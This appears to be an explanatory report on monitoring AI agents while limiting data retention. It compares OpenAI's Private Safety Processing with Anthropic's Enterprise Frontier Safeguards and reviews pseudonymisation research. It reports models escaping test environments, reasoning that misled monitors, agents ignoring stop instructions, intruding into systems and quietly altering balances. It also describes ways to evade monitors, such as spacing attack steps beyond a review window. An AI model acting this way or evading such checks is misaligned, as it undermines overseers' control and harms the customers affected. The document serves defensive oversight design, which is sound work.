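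Faster checks are also possible. After the disclosures in July, Anthropic built a classifier that detects when a model tries to escape a test environment or unexpectedly gains internet access. It blocks the action before the tool call runs, ends the task and alerts a person, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. The classifier might not have stopped the false tip, since that test had internet access by design. Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic has now turned off live internet access in all its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour.

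A monitor that reads everything promptly can still misjudge what it reads. Anthropic tested new chain-of-thought monitors on the break-ins and found that they would have missed the one by Mythos 5 because the model's reasoning misled them.

### Stored content as a target

Stored content can also leak. If a customer sends 1,000 requests a day, a thief who breaks into the provider's storage would find about 30,000 of them under the June policy and none under zero data retention. The provider keeps flagged conversations longer, and some of them will be false alarms from legitimate security or biology work, which can be as sensitive as anything the customer does.

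A provider also cannot fully guarantee when it will delete data. DeepLearning.AI reports that in 2025 a court hearing The New York Times' copyright suit ordered OpenAI to preserve chat logs it would normally delete, including some that users had erased. OpenAI said that customers with zero data retention were unaffected because it had never held their data.

To reduce the risk of theft, Anthropic restricts review of the data, records each access and deletes the data automatically. Eligible organisations can also manage their own encryption keys. When customers use the models through Amazon Bedrock or Google's platform, the stored data remains in those companies' clouds. These measures limit how many people can read the data and how long a thief has to take it. They protect less against a court order, since Anthropic keeps data for longer where the law requires it.

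Retention exposes the data for longer but doesn't add another company to those that handle it, since the provider already processes each prompt to answer it. Whether the longer exposure is worthwhile depends on how much harm the provider finds by reviewing stored data. The best-documented discoveries so far come from Anthropic's own tests, not from customers' stored data.

### Customers who choose a provider that keeps less

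The policy was unpopular, as Anthropic had predicted. Many businesses declined to use Fable 5, according to DeepLearning.AI. The ARC Prize Foundation, which publishes a test of AI reasoning, did not run its verified tests on the model because that would have exposed its private questions. In August OpenAI reaffirmed zero data retention for its most capable models, and The Next Web reports that The Wall Street Journal saw this as an attempt to win dissatisfied Anthropic customers. Anthropic's monitors can't see the traffic of customers who leave, including any harmful runs.

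Attackers can also choose a provider that keeps less data, so one company's retention policy may divert some misuse without preventing it. This matters less for stolen customer credentials and sabotage by an operator's own agent, two of the threats that retention is meant to address, because neither the thief nor the agent can choose the provider.

Anthropic has made concessions to customers rather than hope that its competitors adopt the same rule. It is developing a system that lets customers hold the monitoring data themselves. Until that is ready, eligible customers can use the Fable models with zero data retention for their own internal business applications, although Anthropic can withdraw this option. Its classifiers still check these customers' requests as they arrive, but Anthropic keeps no 30-day record that it could search for patterns across requests.

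## The case for automated review that keeps content from the provider's staff

Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out that many of the companies that objected to Anthropic's 30-day retention policy were objecting to who would review their prompts. They accepted that a program would read them, since a model has to read a prompt to answer it. Rules on privileged legal files and drug-safety reports limit who may see them, and the companies' own staff already have the training and clearance. Storing data with Anthropic would also have required the companies to notify their customers and rewrite contracts.

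That objection does not rule out an automated monitor that reads everything unredacted and sends the provider's staff at most a narrow alert. With the misdirected statement, the monitor would read both email addresses and could notice that they differ. The staff might learn only that a customer's account had triggered a data-theft alert.

OpenAI and Anthropic have each designed a system on this principle. OpenAI previewed Private Safety Processing on 19 August 2026. Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS) on 1 September and opened a public beta in November.

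### What zero data retention covers

Both systems are meant to preserve zero data retention (ZDR). A ZDR contract limits data storage and human review, but the provider's safety software still checks each request. The provider can also keep some results of these checks. Anthropic, for example, keeps the output of its safety classifiers under these contracts so that it can enforce its usage policy.

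The promise has exceptions. According to Anthropic's *API and data retention*, the company can keep flagged content for up to two years even under zero data retention (ZDR). OpenAI keeps images that its systems flag as possible child sexual abuse material and has employees review them, because US law requires the company to report such material.

Some features also need storage to work. Anthropic keeps batches of requests for 29 days and the contents of its code-execution containers for up to 30 days. ZDR doesn't cover data from these features, and Anthropic warns customers with ZDR not to rely on its software to block such requests. An agent that runs code in Anthropic's containers could therefore leave customer data there even though its operator has a ZDR contract.

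Under ZDR, the software judges each request alone, so it can miss the kind of drawn-out attack that led Anthropic to require retention. *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) cites one that Anthropic described in September. The attack targeted roughly 50 organisations. An AI agent delegated parts of it to other agents and kept stolen credentials from one session to the next.

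### How Private Safety Processing works

OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes a process in which OpenAI's existing checks still examine each request from a customer's software individually. The prompt and response stay in storage that the customer controls, where an automated review can read them together with related interactions. OpenAI is also developing a version that stores the content on its own servers, encrypted with keys that the customer holds and that OpenAI's staff would have no copy of.

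If the review finds a risk, the customer receives the full alert. OpenAI receives only the category of activity and its severity, and uses them to decide whether to take action against the customer. OpenAI's staff still cannot open the content. The customer investigates using its own records. If it wants to appeal or explain legitimate work, it can send OpenAI the relevant material.

The system is for business customers. According to The Next Web, Microsoft and Databricks are among the early testers, and the system does not cover consumer ChatGPT plans. OpenAI planned to begin the rollout and publish a technical white paper in September. By early December 2026, it had done neither.

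### How Enterprise Frontier Safeguards works

EFS also moves stored prompts and responses to the customer's own account with a cloud company such as Amazon or Google, under the customer's access rules and audit logs. Pogorelec reports that neither Anthropic nor the cloud company keeps a copy after the transfer. Bonifacic (2026), in *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use*, dates the change to 23 November.

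Automated systems then analyse what Anthropic calls a rolling window of traffic. They look for serious misuse, including attempts to develop cyberweapons or biological weapons, and for signs that someone has stolen a customer's credentials. When they find a suspicious pattern, they create a "Safety Case", a report that contains neither prompts nor responses. The customer's security team can retrieve the report from storage or feed it into the software that collects alerts from its other systems. The team then finds the matching conversations in its own records and works out what happened.

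Anthropic runs the review for customers who use its own platform. On Amazon Bedrock and the Google-managed service, the cloud company runs it, and the data never leaves that company's environment.

| | Private Safety Processing | Enterprise Frontier Safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Status in early December 2026 | Testing with early customers | Public beta |
| Where content is stored | Customer's infrastructure, or OpenAI's servers in a version under development | Customer's own cloud account |
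| Who holds the keys | Customer | Customer, if it chooses that option |
| What the review reads | Prompts and responses across related interactions | Prompts and responses in a rolling window |
| What an alert contains | Full alert for the customer; category and severity for OpenAI | A Safety Case without prompts or responses |
| Who investigates | Customer, while OpenAI decides on enforcement | Customer |
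| What happens on appeal | Customer can share content with OpenAI | No procedure in the announcement |

Customer-owned storage, customer-held keys and fully automated review are separate options in EFS. A company can therefore store its own data and still let Anthropic's staff review flagged content. Anthropic doesn't charge for the system, but the cloud company bills the customer for storing and moving the data. On the most capable models, customer-held keys also disable the feature that makes replies follow a fixed data format.

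### Whether a customer can verify the separation

Both designs need a program that can read content that the operators of its system cannot. Encrypting data with the customer's keys protects it in storage, but the program has to decrypt the data to analyse it. During the analysis, the system holds readable text that its operators might be able to access.

*Improving Safety with Privacy*, a 2026 USENIX Security talk by Tetali, who leads OpenAI's work on private infrastructure, discusses technology that could close this gap. With confidential computing, a processor runs a program in a protected area that even the machine's administrators cannot read. With remote attestation, the hardware issues a signed statement identifying the program it is running. A customer could set its key service to release the key only to a machine running the approved review program. The customer would then have evidence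 of who can read its data, as well as the provider's promise.

Software updates complicate this arrangement because each one changes the program the customer approved. Requiring customers to approve every update would delay urgent fixes to the monitor, but a provider that can update the program alone could install a version that sends out more than a category and a severity. Tetali lists updates among the open challenges, along with appeals, incidents and the question of which parts of a system a customer must trust. OpenAI did not say in its announcement which of these technologies Private Safety Processing uses.

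In CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026), Greyhound Research analyst Sanchit Vir Gogia also considers verification the hard part. Gogia calls the architecture feasible, since security products have worked from derived signals for a generation. But a system can only detect a pattern over time if it retains something, so a customer needs to know what it retains and where. The Next Web observes that, until the white paper appears, outsiders cannot check OpenAI's central claim that the system links interactions without any employee reading them.

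Even a narrow alert discloses something. An alert about biological weapons at a small drug company could hint at confidential research, even if the research is legitimate. But with 20 categories and five levels of severity, an alert would have only 100 possible values, which take fewer than seven bits to record, compared with about 16,000 for a page of plain text. Such a short alert protects the customer well but gives the provider almost no information for checking whether it was right.

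### What the provider can no longer learn

Suppose the 10,000 statement runs from the earlier example took place at an OpenAI customer, and the automated review flagged 115, of which 15 were harmful. If OpenAI's staff could read the flagged runs, they could identify the 100 false alarms and look for what they had in common. With Private Safety Processing, the staff would see only 115 entries with labels such as "data theft, high" and could not tell which 15 were harmful.

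OpenAI would learn more from appeals about its false alarms than about its correct ones. A customer whose honest run led to a suspension has a reason to appeal and share the content, while a customer that confirms a theft has no reason to appeal and may prefer not to publicise it. A monitor adjusted on appeals alone would therefore tend to become less sensitive.

Neither company would hear about the five harmful runs that the review missed. Anthropic found the January break-in from its own tests by searching old transcripts again after learning what to look for. A provider could do something similar by sending an improved program to the customer's storage instead of bringing the data to its own reviewers. This would work only if the customer still had the data and allowed the search. The Stack reports that EFS customers store the data under their own retention policies. Neither company's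 announcement mentions searches of older data.

Anthropic has not disclosed the length of the rolling window, and Help Net Security notes that this makes it hard to judge what an attacker could hide by spreading out the work. If the window were 30 days, an attacker who took one step every 31 days would never have two steps in view at once.

The provider also loses material for improving its monitor. According to Pogorelec, Anthropic does not use content under EFS to train models or classifiers. It can still learn from its own tests and from customers who agree to share cases. Companies can also study how their employees' agents behave. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) includes close monitoring of models that the company uses internally, separately from its protections for customers. But an agent that writes code at an AI company works with different data and tools from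 one that sends bank statements, so a monitor that does well on the coding agent may do worse on the other.

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has published a true positive rate or a false positive rate for its system. They could estimate both without reading customers' content. A tester could plant 100 harmful sessions in a test account and count how many the review flags. Customers could report how many alerts they investigated and dismissed, without saying what was in them. Planted sessions would test for only the kinds of harm testers had thought of, and customers might dismiss some real cases by mistake. Still, these figures would let a buyer compare automated review with a monitor whose alerts the provider's staff can check.

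### Patterns across customers

Moving content into each customer's storage also makes it harder to detect an attack that uses several customers' accounts. Suppose a thief steals credentials from two banks and splits an attack between their accounts. Each bank's store then holds half of the evidence, and some information has to leave both stores and be combined elsewhere to connect the halves.

OpenAI and Anthropic both say they want to detect activity coordinated across accounts. They do not explain whether the review can link accounts from different customers, or what it would compare. The provider could compare the alerts it receives, but that helps only if each half of an attack split between two accounts is suspicious enough to produce an alert. Statistics pooled from many customers could show a general rise in attacks, but privacy protections on such statistics hide individual contributions,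 so they are a poor way to find one rare case.

### When the customer is the wrongdoer

Letting the customer investigate works best when the customer is the victim. If a thief uses a bank's stolen credentials at night, the bank can check which employee they belong to and whether that person was working. Anthropic could not easily do this even with the full text of the prompts. The case is similar when an employee misuses the company's account, as long as someone else reads the alerts.

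If the company is responsible for the misuse, the alert goes to the people who committed it. They learn that the monitor detected them and can change their methods. In a small company, one person might both commit the misuse and receive the alert. A company that sells a product built on the model has a different conflict of interest, since the wrongdoer may be one of its paying users.

Private Safety Processing gives OpenAI some protection against this, because OpenAI also receives a signal and can act on it. But the signal is weak evidence. A firm that tests banks' defences with their permission and a criminal group that attacks them could both trigger the signal "cyberattack, high". On appeal, the firm can share its contract and prompts, but the criminal group can choose to share only its most innocent conversations, and OpenAI's staff cannot open the others to compare.

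With EFS, the flags go directly to the customer, and Anthropic's announcement mentions no signal to its own staff. Anthropic may still be able to investigate a dishonest customer, since it reserves the right to keep flagged content for up to two years under ZDR. Its documentation does not exempt EFS from that rule, but Pogorelec's account, in which Anthropic keeps no copies after the transfer, suggests that the rule may not apply. If the rule applies, honest customers have less privacy than Anthropic appears to promise. Without it, customers have more privacy, but Anthropic would find it harder to investigate a dishonest one.

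A dishonest customer might also delete or alter records in its own storage before the review compares them, which could hide a pattern across several requests by removing its earlier part. The checks on individual requests would still apply, because every request passes through the provider on its way to the model. The provider could detect missing or changed records by keeping a short digital fingerprint of each one, without storing its content. Neither announcement says whether the systems do this.

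Both companies reduce the risk by limiting who can take part. OpenAI offers ZDR to eligible customers, and Anthropic approves each organisation. A large, regulated bank is unlikely to be a front for criminals. But as a provider admits more and smaller customers, it has to rely less on this screening and more on the monitor.

### Customers without the staff to investigate

The banks that helped design EFS have large security departments. Anthropic consulted more than 100 customers, including a quarter of the Fortune 100, and eight members of a group for systemically important financial companies worked on the details. Help Net Security describes these companies as a self-selected group of large buyers, and warns security managers that they must now provide the staff to handle the queue of alerts.

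For a smaller company, the queue could be a serious burden. If each of the 115 flagged runs took 20 minutes to investigate, someone would spend about 38 hours on them and find 15 harmful ones. Since a Safety Case contains no prompts or responses, the investigator must also find the right conversations in the company's own logs and know enough about AI agents to interpret them. Gogia likewise says that zero data retention in OpenAI's system moves the work of investigation to the customer.

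An alert helps only if someone reads it. Under the 30-day policy, Anthropic's approved reviewers can open a flagged conversation whether or not the customer has noticed anything. A small company that uses EFS can keep this help by moving the data to its own storage but leaving Anthropic's human review on. It could also hire an outside security firm, but that firm's staff would then read the content, and the company would again have to add a supplier to its contracts.

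A company with the staff to investigate may do so better than the provider could. Its employees know which customers an agent was supposed to contact and whether an unusual transfer had approval. A reviewer at OpenAI or Anthropic would see the conversation but might have to ask the company for those facts.

### Misuse by people and sabotage by agents

Most of the harm these systems look for starts with a person, such as someone who asks for help with a biological weapon, repeatedly tests the model's safeguards or logs in with a stolen key. Such requests often have recognisable content, so a provider can build one monitor for all its customers.

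Both companies also mention agents that exceed their instructions. OpenAI's example is a system that keeps acting after someone tells it to stop. Pogorelec reports that EFS can help find agents that exploit software vulnerabilities to enter an internal database or an outside system without permission. These actions would look wrong in almost any company.

Sabotage can be much less conspicuous. If an agent changes a few balances in customers' statements, its prompts, tool calls and emails may look like those of an honest run. The automated review can read all of that content, but it also needs the correct balances to detect the change. It could compare the statements with an earlier tool result if the agent had retrieved the correct figures. Otherwise, only the bank's records would show the change. Even with the correct figures available, a monitor designed to find cyberattacks might not make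 the comparison.

The misdirected statement poses the same problem on a smaller scale. The monitor would have both addresses, but whether it raised an alert would depend on whether its designers had told it to check recipients. Sending one statement to the wrong address does not resemble any kind of misuse that Anthropic lists for EFS.

A bank could run its own monitor on the stored content, with access to the bank's customer database and rules about recipients. Customer-owned storage makes this easier, because the bank already has the prompts and responses in one place. The bank would be responsible for building and testing the monitor. Gogia cautions that Private Safety Processing detects abuse but does not provide the complete record a company needs for its own investigations.

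The stored content may also not be enough to establish intent, since the two announcements describe it as prompts, responses or activity data and do not specify whether it includes the agent's chain of thought. Coverage of agents is also incomplete in EFS, because Anthropic's service for hosting long-running agents does not run sessions under it. A customer that wants this form of monitoring has to run the agent's software itself.

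## The case for hiding identities but keeping comparisons

To check whether agents send statements to the right customers, a monitor only needs to know whether each recipient is the person in the request, not who that person is. Many other checks also compare two values, such as the total in a report and the total in the database. On this view, the exporter should hide the values in a trace but preserve the relations between them. It can state the result of a comparison, or replace the values with pseudonyms that the monitor can compare itself.

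OpenAI's and Anthropic's automated reviews process the full content, so customers have to trust that none of it reaches the provider's staff. Hiding identities means the monitor never receives them, which makes this approach better suited to an outside company or a human reviewer.

The EDPB's *Pseudonymisation when and how to apply it* (2025) describes a similar arrangement at a company whose app gives medical advice. Quality-control staff work only with pseudonymised records when they check the advice against medical guidelines. If they find that a patient received wrong advice, they pass the pseudonym and a message to another team, which can look up the patient and send the message. Similarly, a bank's monitor could flag a statement sent to `person-2`, and someone with access to the original trace could find out who that is.

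### How an exporter computes comparison facts

To check the statement's recipient, the exporter uses the account number in the request to look up the customer's email address in the bank's database. It puts that address and the one in the email tool's arguments into the same form, for instance by decoding them and ignoring capital letters, and compares them. The monitor receives "yes", "no" or "unknown". The exporter reports "unknown" when the lookup fails, because "no" would cause false alarms and "yes" could hide a theft.

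Xu and colleagues built an exporter that computed facts about the stages of a workflow without naming any customer or giving any amount. For each stage, it reported whether all, some or none of the records belonged to the requested customer, how many different owners they had, how many amounts were negative and whether all amounts were whole dollars. For each pair of stages, it reported whether the number of transactions matched and whether one sum was equal to the other, larger, smaller, its negative or a hundred times as large.

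A comparison fact can give the monitor information that the raw trace lacks. If an agent alters customers' balances, an exporter with access to the bank's database could report the difference even when the correct figures never appear in the trace.

### How keyed pseudonyms work

One way to make a pseudonym is to apply a hash function, which turns any text into a string of fixed length. The same text always gives the same string, and nobody can calculate the text directly from the string. But an attacker can hash a list of guesses and look for a match. ENISA's *Deploying Pseudonymisation Techniques* (2022), a guide from the EU's cybersecurity agency, describes plain hashes as weak for this reason. A computer that tests ten million guesses a second can try every ten-digit account number in under 17 minutes.

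A keyed hash, usually called an HMAC, combines the value with a secret key, so an attacker without the key cannot test guesses. Xia and Park (2026), in *SlotGuard*, a system that replaces private values before they reach a model provider, use this formula:

- identifier = HMAC(key, type of value + value)

The type might be "email" or "hostname". Because the type is part of the input, the exporter has to classify values consistently. Otherwise, `a@example.com` could receive one identifier as an email address and another as a login name.

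The exporter also has to find every form a value takes. The notifications in the test by Xu and colleagues included email addresses encoded for web links, split across two fields, or written with "at" and "dot". The researchers' keyed pseudonyms covered all of these forms. A simpler method that substituted tokens from a dictionary treated them inconsistently, and a matching program could still single out the customer in 161 of 240 runs.

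How long the key lasts determines which runs a reader can connect. Suppose customer A appears in 50 runs. With one permanent key, A has the same pseudonym in all of them, and anyone who obtains the traces can assemble a history of A's dealings with the bank. With a new key for each run, A has 50 unrelated pseudonyms, but the monitor can still compare values within each run. *Cryptographic Foundations of Pseudonymisation for Personal Data Protection* (Limniotis, 2026) describes the same principle for databases, where using a different pseudonym in each one prevents linking between them but allows it within each.

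Using a new key for each run also hides patterns across runs. In the earlier example of forty customers' statements sent to `x@example.com`, that address would become forty different pseudonyms. The operator could keep each key for a month, which would reveal the pattern but also give a thief a month of linked records. Alternatively, the exporter could store the addresses itself and pass on a fact such as "this recipient has received statements belonging to 40 customers".

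Someone who holds a run's key can calculate a known customer's pseudonym in that run. If customer A complains, a reviewer with the keys could therefore find the steps that concern A without opening every original trace. A thief with the keys and a customer list can do the same for anyone on the list, so the keys need as much protection as the original traces.

Pseudonymised traces can still fall under data-protection law. The EDPB considers them personal data as long as someone can use additional information to link them back to a person, even if a different organisation holds that information. Limniotis notes that a more recent judgment of the EU's Court of Justice revised the basis for deciding whether data is pseudonymous or anonymous.

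### Fifteen exports of the same runs

Xu and colleagues compared these methods with ordinary redaction on three synthetic workflows that handle many customers' data. One reads a file and delivers selected records, another reconciles customers' totals, and the third adds up transactions for a report. The researchers injected seven types of fault. Four were structural: wrong adapter settings, outdated references, incomplete reading of the data and the wrong method of writing the output. A fifth changed the amounts. The other two were ownership faults, in which the workflow selected the wrong customer's records or mixed in another customer's. The final test had 240 runs, 30 for each type of fault and 30 with no fault.

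The researchers exported every run under 15 policies. A rule-based program read each export and could choose a correction from a public list of permitted settings. The researchers then reran the workflow on a copy of the data and checked whether the output was right. This test is stricter than checking whether the program noticed a fault, because a correct diagnosis can still lead to a bad correction.

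A matching program with a catalogue of 32 possible customers tested the privacy of the same exports. It searched them for identifiers and parts of identifiers, and succeeded if the customer in the request scored higher than every other candidate.

| Export | Correct output (of 210 faulty runs) | Customer singled out (of 240 runs) |
|---|---|---|
| Raw | 210 | 65 |
| Pattern rules | 140 | 225 |
| Field removal | 140 | 221 |
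| Presidio, a general detector of personal data | 184 | 202 |
| Metadata only | 115 | 0 |
| Comparison facts | 210 | 0 |
| Pseudonyms with a new key for each run | 210 | 0 |

Twenty of the faulty runs produced the right output without any correction, so a program that did nothing would have scored 20.

Pattern rules and field removal did badly on both measures. With either, the program detected none of the 60 ownership faults, because it could no longer compare the records with the request. It also missed 10 of the 30 changed amounts, because it needed the requested customer's identity to add up the right source records. The matching program still singled out the customer in more than 90% of runs, because identifiers remained in places such as filter settings and transaction keys. A simpler matching program singled out only 49 customers after pattern redaction, so an operator who tested redaction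 with a basic search could greatly underestimate the exposure.

The low figure for raw traces is misleading. The traces exposed the requested customer's identifier in all 240 runs, but they often exposed other customers' identifiers too, which produced ties. Pattern redaction removed some competing matches, which made the right customer easier to pick out.

Metadata protected identities completely against this matching program and was enough to detect 115 of the 120 structural faults, but it revealed none of the ownership faults. It might be enough for an operator who wants to know why an agent's software keeps failing, but it would be a poor choice for finding data sent to the wrong person.

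### What counts and fingerprints give away

Comparison facts and pseudonyms hid the customers' identifiers, but all 15 exports still contained row counts. An attacker who knew how many records each customer had could single out the requested customer in 97 of the 240 runs, whichever export they read. At a bank, a business with an unusually large number of transactions might be recognisable this way.

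When Xu and colleagues removed seven counts from the export with comparison facts, this attack found nobody, and the rule-based program still produced the right output in all 210 faulty runs. A monitor for data theft might perform worse without the counts, since it may rely on them to detect bulk copying. The exporter could replace the exact count with a range, or with a fact such as "more records than the task requires: yes". The researchers suggest testing other summaries of counts but did not test any.

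They also tested how easily someone could tell that two traces concerned the same customer and the same input data. They measured this with AUC, the probability that a matching pair looks more alike than a non-matching pair. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 means perfect separation.

| Export | File workflow | Reconciliation workflow | Aggregation workflow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pseudonyms with one key for all runs | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
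| Pseudonyms with a new key for each run | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.96 |
| Comparison facts | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.66 |

New keys prevented linking in the reconciliation workflow but barely reduced it in the aggregation workflow. Linking may have persisted there because the exports kept digests, which are short fingerprints calculated from the original data and do not change with the key. The researchers did not measure how much the digests contributed. An exporter that changes its keys for every run would be wise to calculate its digests with a new key too.

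### A second diagnostic program

The perfect score for comparison facts is less impressive than it looks, because the researchers chose the facts and wrote the rule-based program with the same faults in mind. So they wrote a second program that uses different logic. It lists the permitted corrections, keeps those that would address every irregularity it has found, and acts only if one is better than the rest. They tested it on 48 new runs, 42 of them faulty.

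The second program produced the right output in all 42 faulty runs with either raw traces or pseudonyms, in 39 with comparison facts, and in 28 with either pattern rules or field removal. Xu and colleagues had decided beforehand that an export should lose no more than two successes compared with the raw trace, so comparison facts missed this limit by one.

In two of the three lost cases, the workflow had used the wrong delimiter, the character that separates columns in a file. The export recorded that the file could not be read properly but left out the delimiter setting, so the program could not find the cause.

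The third was a wrong-customer fault. The facts correctly showed that the records belonged to someone else, and that the source and the output had the same number of transactions but different sums. The sums differed only because the two customers had made different transactions, but the program concluded that something had changed the amounts. It then found two plans, each of which would have selected the right customer but also changed an unrelated setting for amounts. Neither plan was better, so the program did nothing. With pseudonyms, the transaction identifiers showed that these were different transactions, and the program ignored the sums.

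This third loss would matter less for a monitor, which only has to flag the run, and the ownership mismatch was plainly stated in the facts. The delimiter cases show a more general weakness of summaries, which can leave out the one detail that explains a problem.

Pseudonyms did better because they left the rest of the trace readable, including individual transactions and settings. This also makes them less private than comparison facts. They also don't protect trade secrets, such as the procedures that Xu, He and Fung recovered from raw traces.

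Both diagnostic programs follow fixed rules, whereas many monitors are language models. In a smaller test, Xu and colleagues had a small language model, Qwen2.5-3B, run one of the workflows 144 times. The rule-based program detected all 36 ownership faults in these runs when the exports kept comparison facts, and none when they were redacted with pattern rules or field removal. But when a model had to name the type of fault from at most 768 tokens of each export, it was right in 30 of the 144 runs with comparison facts and 26 with metadata only, a difference small enough to be chance. The model could read very little of each trace, so a stronger monitor might make better use of the facts, but this study does not show that.

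### Substitutes an agent can work with

An operator could also replace private values before they reach the agent's model. Xia and Park designed SlotGuard to do this on the operator's machine. The model and any monitor at the provider receive substitutes, and SlotGuard restores the real values when a local tool needs them.

The substitutes keep some of the structure of the originals. For example, SlotGuard turns the path `/Users/alice/acme/legal/layoff_bob.pdf` into `[REPO_ROOT_1]/legal/[SENSITIVE_DOC_1].pdf`. A reader can see that the agent opened a PDF in the legal folder but not whom it concerns. SlotGuard replaces a password or access key with a fake one in the same format and reuses that fake wherever the original appears.

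This structure made a large difference to the agents' work. In a test with 200 tasks, four models completed 93.5% to 100% of them with the original values and 2.5% after generic redaction. With labels that gave the type of value and a stable code, they completed 20.5% to 38.5%, and with SlotGuard they completed 89.5% to 100%. A stable code would let a reader compare values, but the models also needed replacements in a realistic format, such as paths that looked like paths and keys that looked like keys.

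The experiments measured whether agents could finish their tasks, not whether a monitor could detect harm, but a monitor might still benefit. If an agent reads a password from a settings file and later puts it in an email, the same invented password appears in both places, so the monitor can see that the password was copied without learning the real one. However, a human reviewer can't tell an invented password from a real one by looking at it.

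SlotGuard removed all the sensitive text that Xia and Park had marked in 9,229 file paths, and all 852 credentials they had planted. This required storing values from earlier steps. Without those stored values, 23.5% of the credentials leaked, because they appeared in pieces that a reader could put back together. The researchers caution that SlotGuard can miss sensitive values in real use, and they did not test it against a capable attacker who tries to work out the hidden values from context.

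### Finding where a failure began

After a monitor flags the misdirected statement, a reviewer has to find out whether the agent chose the wrong address or received it from a faulty lookup, because only the first could be sabotage by the agent.

*TelemetrySuffBench* (Zhu and Pu, 2026) tested how much of a trace a model needs to find the origin of a failure. Five models read several versions of 312 synthetic traces. In 216 of these traces, the task was to update record A, but one step introduced a valid reference to record B. Later steps followed the reference correctly and updated B, and a final check then reported the mismatch.

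The models detected nearly every failure when given the full traces. The weakest model, Qwen 3.7 Max, identified the exact step where the failure began in 33.8% of faulty runs, and the strongest, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, did so in 97.2%. When given only metadata or common telemetry fields, the models still detected almost every failure but found the origin in at most 0.5% of cases. They nearly always chose the step where the damage appeared instead. Replacing all content with one redaction label made the models just as bad at finding the origin, and it also made some of them worse at detecting failures.

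The high detection rates are weak evidence of how well a monitor would detect covert harm, because each faulty run contained a failed check whose status remained visible in the metadata. By contrast, when an agent emails a statement to the wrong person, the email tool returns a success status.

Zhu and Pu then hid one kind of information at a time. When they hid the chosen reference, no model found the origin in any run. When they hid the list showing which record each reference stood for, accuracy ranged from 9.0% to 66.0%. But the models found the origin in 86.1% to 100% of cases when given a reduced trace with only four kinds of information: the chosen reference, the list of records, the component responsible for each step, and the expected and actual results. Qwen 3.7 Max was more than twice as accurate with this reduced trace as with the full one.

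That result supports the idea that a few well-chosen relations can be more useful than a long record. The researchers always replaced hidden information with a single label, so they did not test whether pseudonyms for the references would have worked as well. Pseudonyms probably would have, because what mattered was which record a reference pointed to, not what the reference was called.

Reduced traces can also make a model overconfident. In some versions, two traces with different origins looked identical, so the right answer was that the evidence was insufficient. When these versions kept a lot of detail, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Qwen 3.7 Max named a single origin every time, although the instructions allowed them to decline. Claude Opus 5 did so in 12.5% of cases, and in none when Zhu and Pu told it to rule out the alternatives first. That instruction made no difference to the other two models.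 A monitor with the same tendency could blame an agent for a database error.

### Identifying people from context

Replacing a name leaves other clues to who someone is, such as their profession, town or date of birth. Xu and colleagues used a matching program that did not check for these clues, and they designed their pseudonyms to replace the same forms of identifier that the program searched for. The program singled out no one, which shows that the pseudonyms covered those forms, but not that the traces were anonymous.

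AI agents can combine clues that earlier methods could not easily use. Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, gave an agent redacted interviews in which scientists described how they used AI. The agent searched the web for the methods and equipment the scientists mentioned, and identified six people. In another test, the researchers masked names, email addresses and file paths in 30 chat logs from a group of at most 12 possible users, and the agent identified one person. These small numbers do not show how often such an attack would succeed, but many agent traces contain at least as much context as a chat log.

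The same researchers repeated a well-known attack on film ratings that Netflix had released under anonymous user numbers. They selected 1,000 users and assumed that the attacker knew roughly when and how a person had rated two films. GPT-5 found the right user in 79.2% of cases, Claude 4.5 in 53.3%, and a method designed for the purpose in 56.0%. The attack works because all of a user's ratings carry the same user number. If each rating had a different number, an attacker could not search for a user who had rated both films. Using a new key for each run similarly prevents an attacker from linking one person's records across runs.

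Such attacks are also cheap. In *Agentic AI-Powered Re-Identification* (2026), a system of AI agents used simulated location records based on volunteers to identify 72% of the people who could be identified unambiguously. Each attempt took 17 minutes and cost $2.24 on average. Location records probably reveal more than most business traces, since they show where someone lives and works.

A monitor might even identify people by accident. Ko and colleagues gave models two small tables, one anonymous and one that identified people, and asked an ordinary business question that required both. Nobody asked the models to identify anyone, but Claude 4.5 matched the one person who appeared in both tables 77% of the time, and GPT-5 did so 13% of the time. Telling the models to protect privacy cut the rates to 7% and zero, though they completed somewhat fewer tasks. An operator could give its monitor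 a similar instruction and deny it access to the web and to customer lists.

### What someone must decide in advance

Comparison facts cover only what someone thought to check. Suppose the exporter checks that each statement goes to the right customer and that the balances add up to the total in the database. If an agent moves €500 from one customer's balance to another's, both checks pass because every recipient is correct and the total is unchanged. Only a comparison of each balance would have revealed the change.

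Pseudonyms require less foresight, because the monitor can compare any two pseudonymized values. In the exports that Xu and colleagues tested, the amounts also remained readable, so a monitor could have noticed the altered balances if the correct ones appeared earlier in the trace. But pseudonyms hide what kind of person or system a value refers to, so `person-2` could be a colleague at the bank or a stranger. The exporter could add a label such as "address outside the bank", but someone must again foresee that the distinction will matter.

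A mismatch can be harmless, for example if customer A asked the bank to send the statement to an accountant. If 2% of 10,000 honest runs involve such a request, a monitor that flags every mismatch will raise 200 false alarms. To avoid them, the monitor needs either the text of the customer's request or another fact showing whether the customer authorised the recipient. The experiments offer little guidance on false alarms because only 30 of the 240 runs in the main test had no fault. A monitor that wrongly flags 1% of honest runs would have a 74% chance of flagging none of those 30.

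None of these studies involved deliberate sabotage, which is the largest gap in the evidence. The researchers injected the faults themselves, and in the study by Xu and colleagues every fault had a correction on the list of permitted settings. The faults were not disguised as normal work, whereas a saboteur could choose a harm that passes the exporter's comparisons. The perfect scores show that comparison facts and pseudonyms can preserve evidence of faults the designers expected, but they don't measure how often a monitor would catch an agent that is trying to hide what it does.

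## What redaction costs a monitor in principle

Supporters of full access argue that redaction weakens a monitor because nobody knows in advance which details will matter. Supporters of comparison facts reply that a monitor can notice harm without seeing names. Probability theory settles part of this dispute by showing that redaction can never help a monitor that makes perfect use of what it reads, but does not always weaken it.

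The exporter produces a redacted trace by applying its rules to the full one, perhaps with some randomness, such as a fresh key for pseudonyms. A monitor with the full trace could apply the same rules and make the same decision as a monitor that sees only the redacted version, so it can always do at least as well.

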